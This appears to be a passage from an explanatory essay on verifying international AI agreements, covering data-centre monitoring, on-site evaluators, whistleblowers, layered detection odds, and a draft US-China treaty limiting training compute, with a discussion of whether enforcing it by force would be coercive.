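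**Data-centre monitoring.** Knowing a chip's location does not tell inspectors what it is being used for. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a new model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would allow ordinary use but prevent large-scale training.

They could also check the operator's account of its work. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, or power meters would help estimate how much computing took place. A small group of computers that both sides trust would then repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the declared work did not account for all the computing, the operator would have to explain the rest.

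Baker and colleagues identify plausible solutions to every problem they found, but warn that states could probably evade the monitoring devices until researchers develop and test them much further. Features built into chips could reveal the most, but China would have to trust an American design or the United States a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand secret tampering by a state.

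Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, which increases the risk of spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to AI.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company might find out whether its safety tests were honest, which a power meter cannot show. Amodei's November proposals, quoted by Lifland, would require every frontier company to admit evaluators who assess its safety practices and verify that those practices operate as described.

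Other industries have precedents for on-site inspection. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These inspectors have legal authority, which matters because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they publish or ask them to leave.

Evaluators from a rival state would be much harder to accept. A Chinese expert with an employee's access to OpenAI could learn how to build its models while checking whether they were safe. Evaluators from a third country might be easier to agree on, but both sides would still worry about leaks.

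**Whistleblowers.** A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, so they could be available before most other methods. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues want states to offer informants asylum and to cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, protections the NPT lacks. Even so, reporting a secret project would probably be riskier for an engineer in China than in the United States, so whistleblowing may expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating.

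Using several methods together raises the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation, those three together would catch it 66% of the time, and all six 88%. In the earlier example, the strong state complied only if q was above 80%. The three layers that rely on people, which are the ones available now, would therefore not deter it, but all six would if a response were certain. The 30% figure is only an illustration, and a state that could evade one layer might well evade others.

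### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead it. The main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

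| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses considered safe |

Further training of existing models could use no more than 10²³ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

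The limits are strict, given that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. Without such a ban, a permitted training run could achieve after three years what once took 27 times as much computing.

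States would register their chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. With credible evidence of a hidden project, inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Penalties would begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could carry out cyber sabotage, seize chips or bomb a data centre. This is deterrence by sabotage under published rules, which would require the attacker to explain its purpose, name its targets and state what would make it stop.

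Members could buy chips from one another, while sellers would normally refuse non-members. A non-member that pursued superintelligence would face the same attacks as a member that did so. A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

Part of this design may already be out of date. The design focuses on training because models in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that models have reached this point or are close to it.

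Monitoring use is harder. The most promising approach, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to keep a model's weights in a few secure, monitored places. This cannot work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Would enforcing it be coercion?

Whether a penalty is coercive depends on what its target is entitled to. A member that joined freely and then broke the rules would have little reason to call the penalties it had accepted coercive. Refusing to sell chips to a non-member would also usually be hard bargaining rather than coercion, unless the seller had promised to supply them.

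Threatening force against non-members is harder to justify legally. The draft presents such attacks as self-defence, which is as doubtful as it is for sabotage without a treaty. A treaty also cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, and consent that members obtained by threatening force would probably be void. UN Security Council authorisation would solve much of the legal problem, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

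Whether threatening force is morally coercive depends on how dangerous the forbidden activity is. No state is entitled to expose everyone else to a serious risk of extinction, so threatening to stop a project that really did so would not be coercion. But the draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that trained a translation model slightly above the threshold would face the same presumption as one racing to build a system that could overpower humanity. Using force against the country with the translation model would be coercive on almost any account, although the draft requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate.

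The treaty's limits on training nearly meet Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. They apply to everyone and restrict the leading states most. A country that did not know whether it would be strong or weak might well accept them.

A weak state would have much less reason to accept how the treaty makes decisions. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council, which acts by consensus. Together they could amend the treaty for everyone. Either could block a Brazilian hospital's training run, an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that it had cheated. A weak state that left would have to surrender its chips, but nobody could easily make the United States or China do so.

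Each of the two could still use its own intelligence agencies to watch the other, and the draft would let either act without the council's prior approval. Other members would have little protection if both cheated or agreed to overlook each other's violations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fairer rule for inspections. A surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the right is not enough if states are afraid to use it. But the same rule would let weaker members of an AI treaty have inspectors sent to an American or Chinese data centre, which the present draft does not allow.
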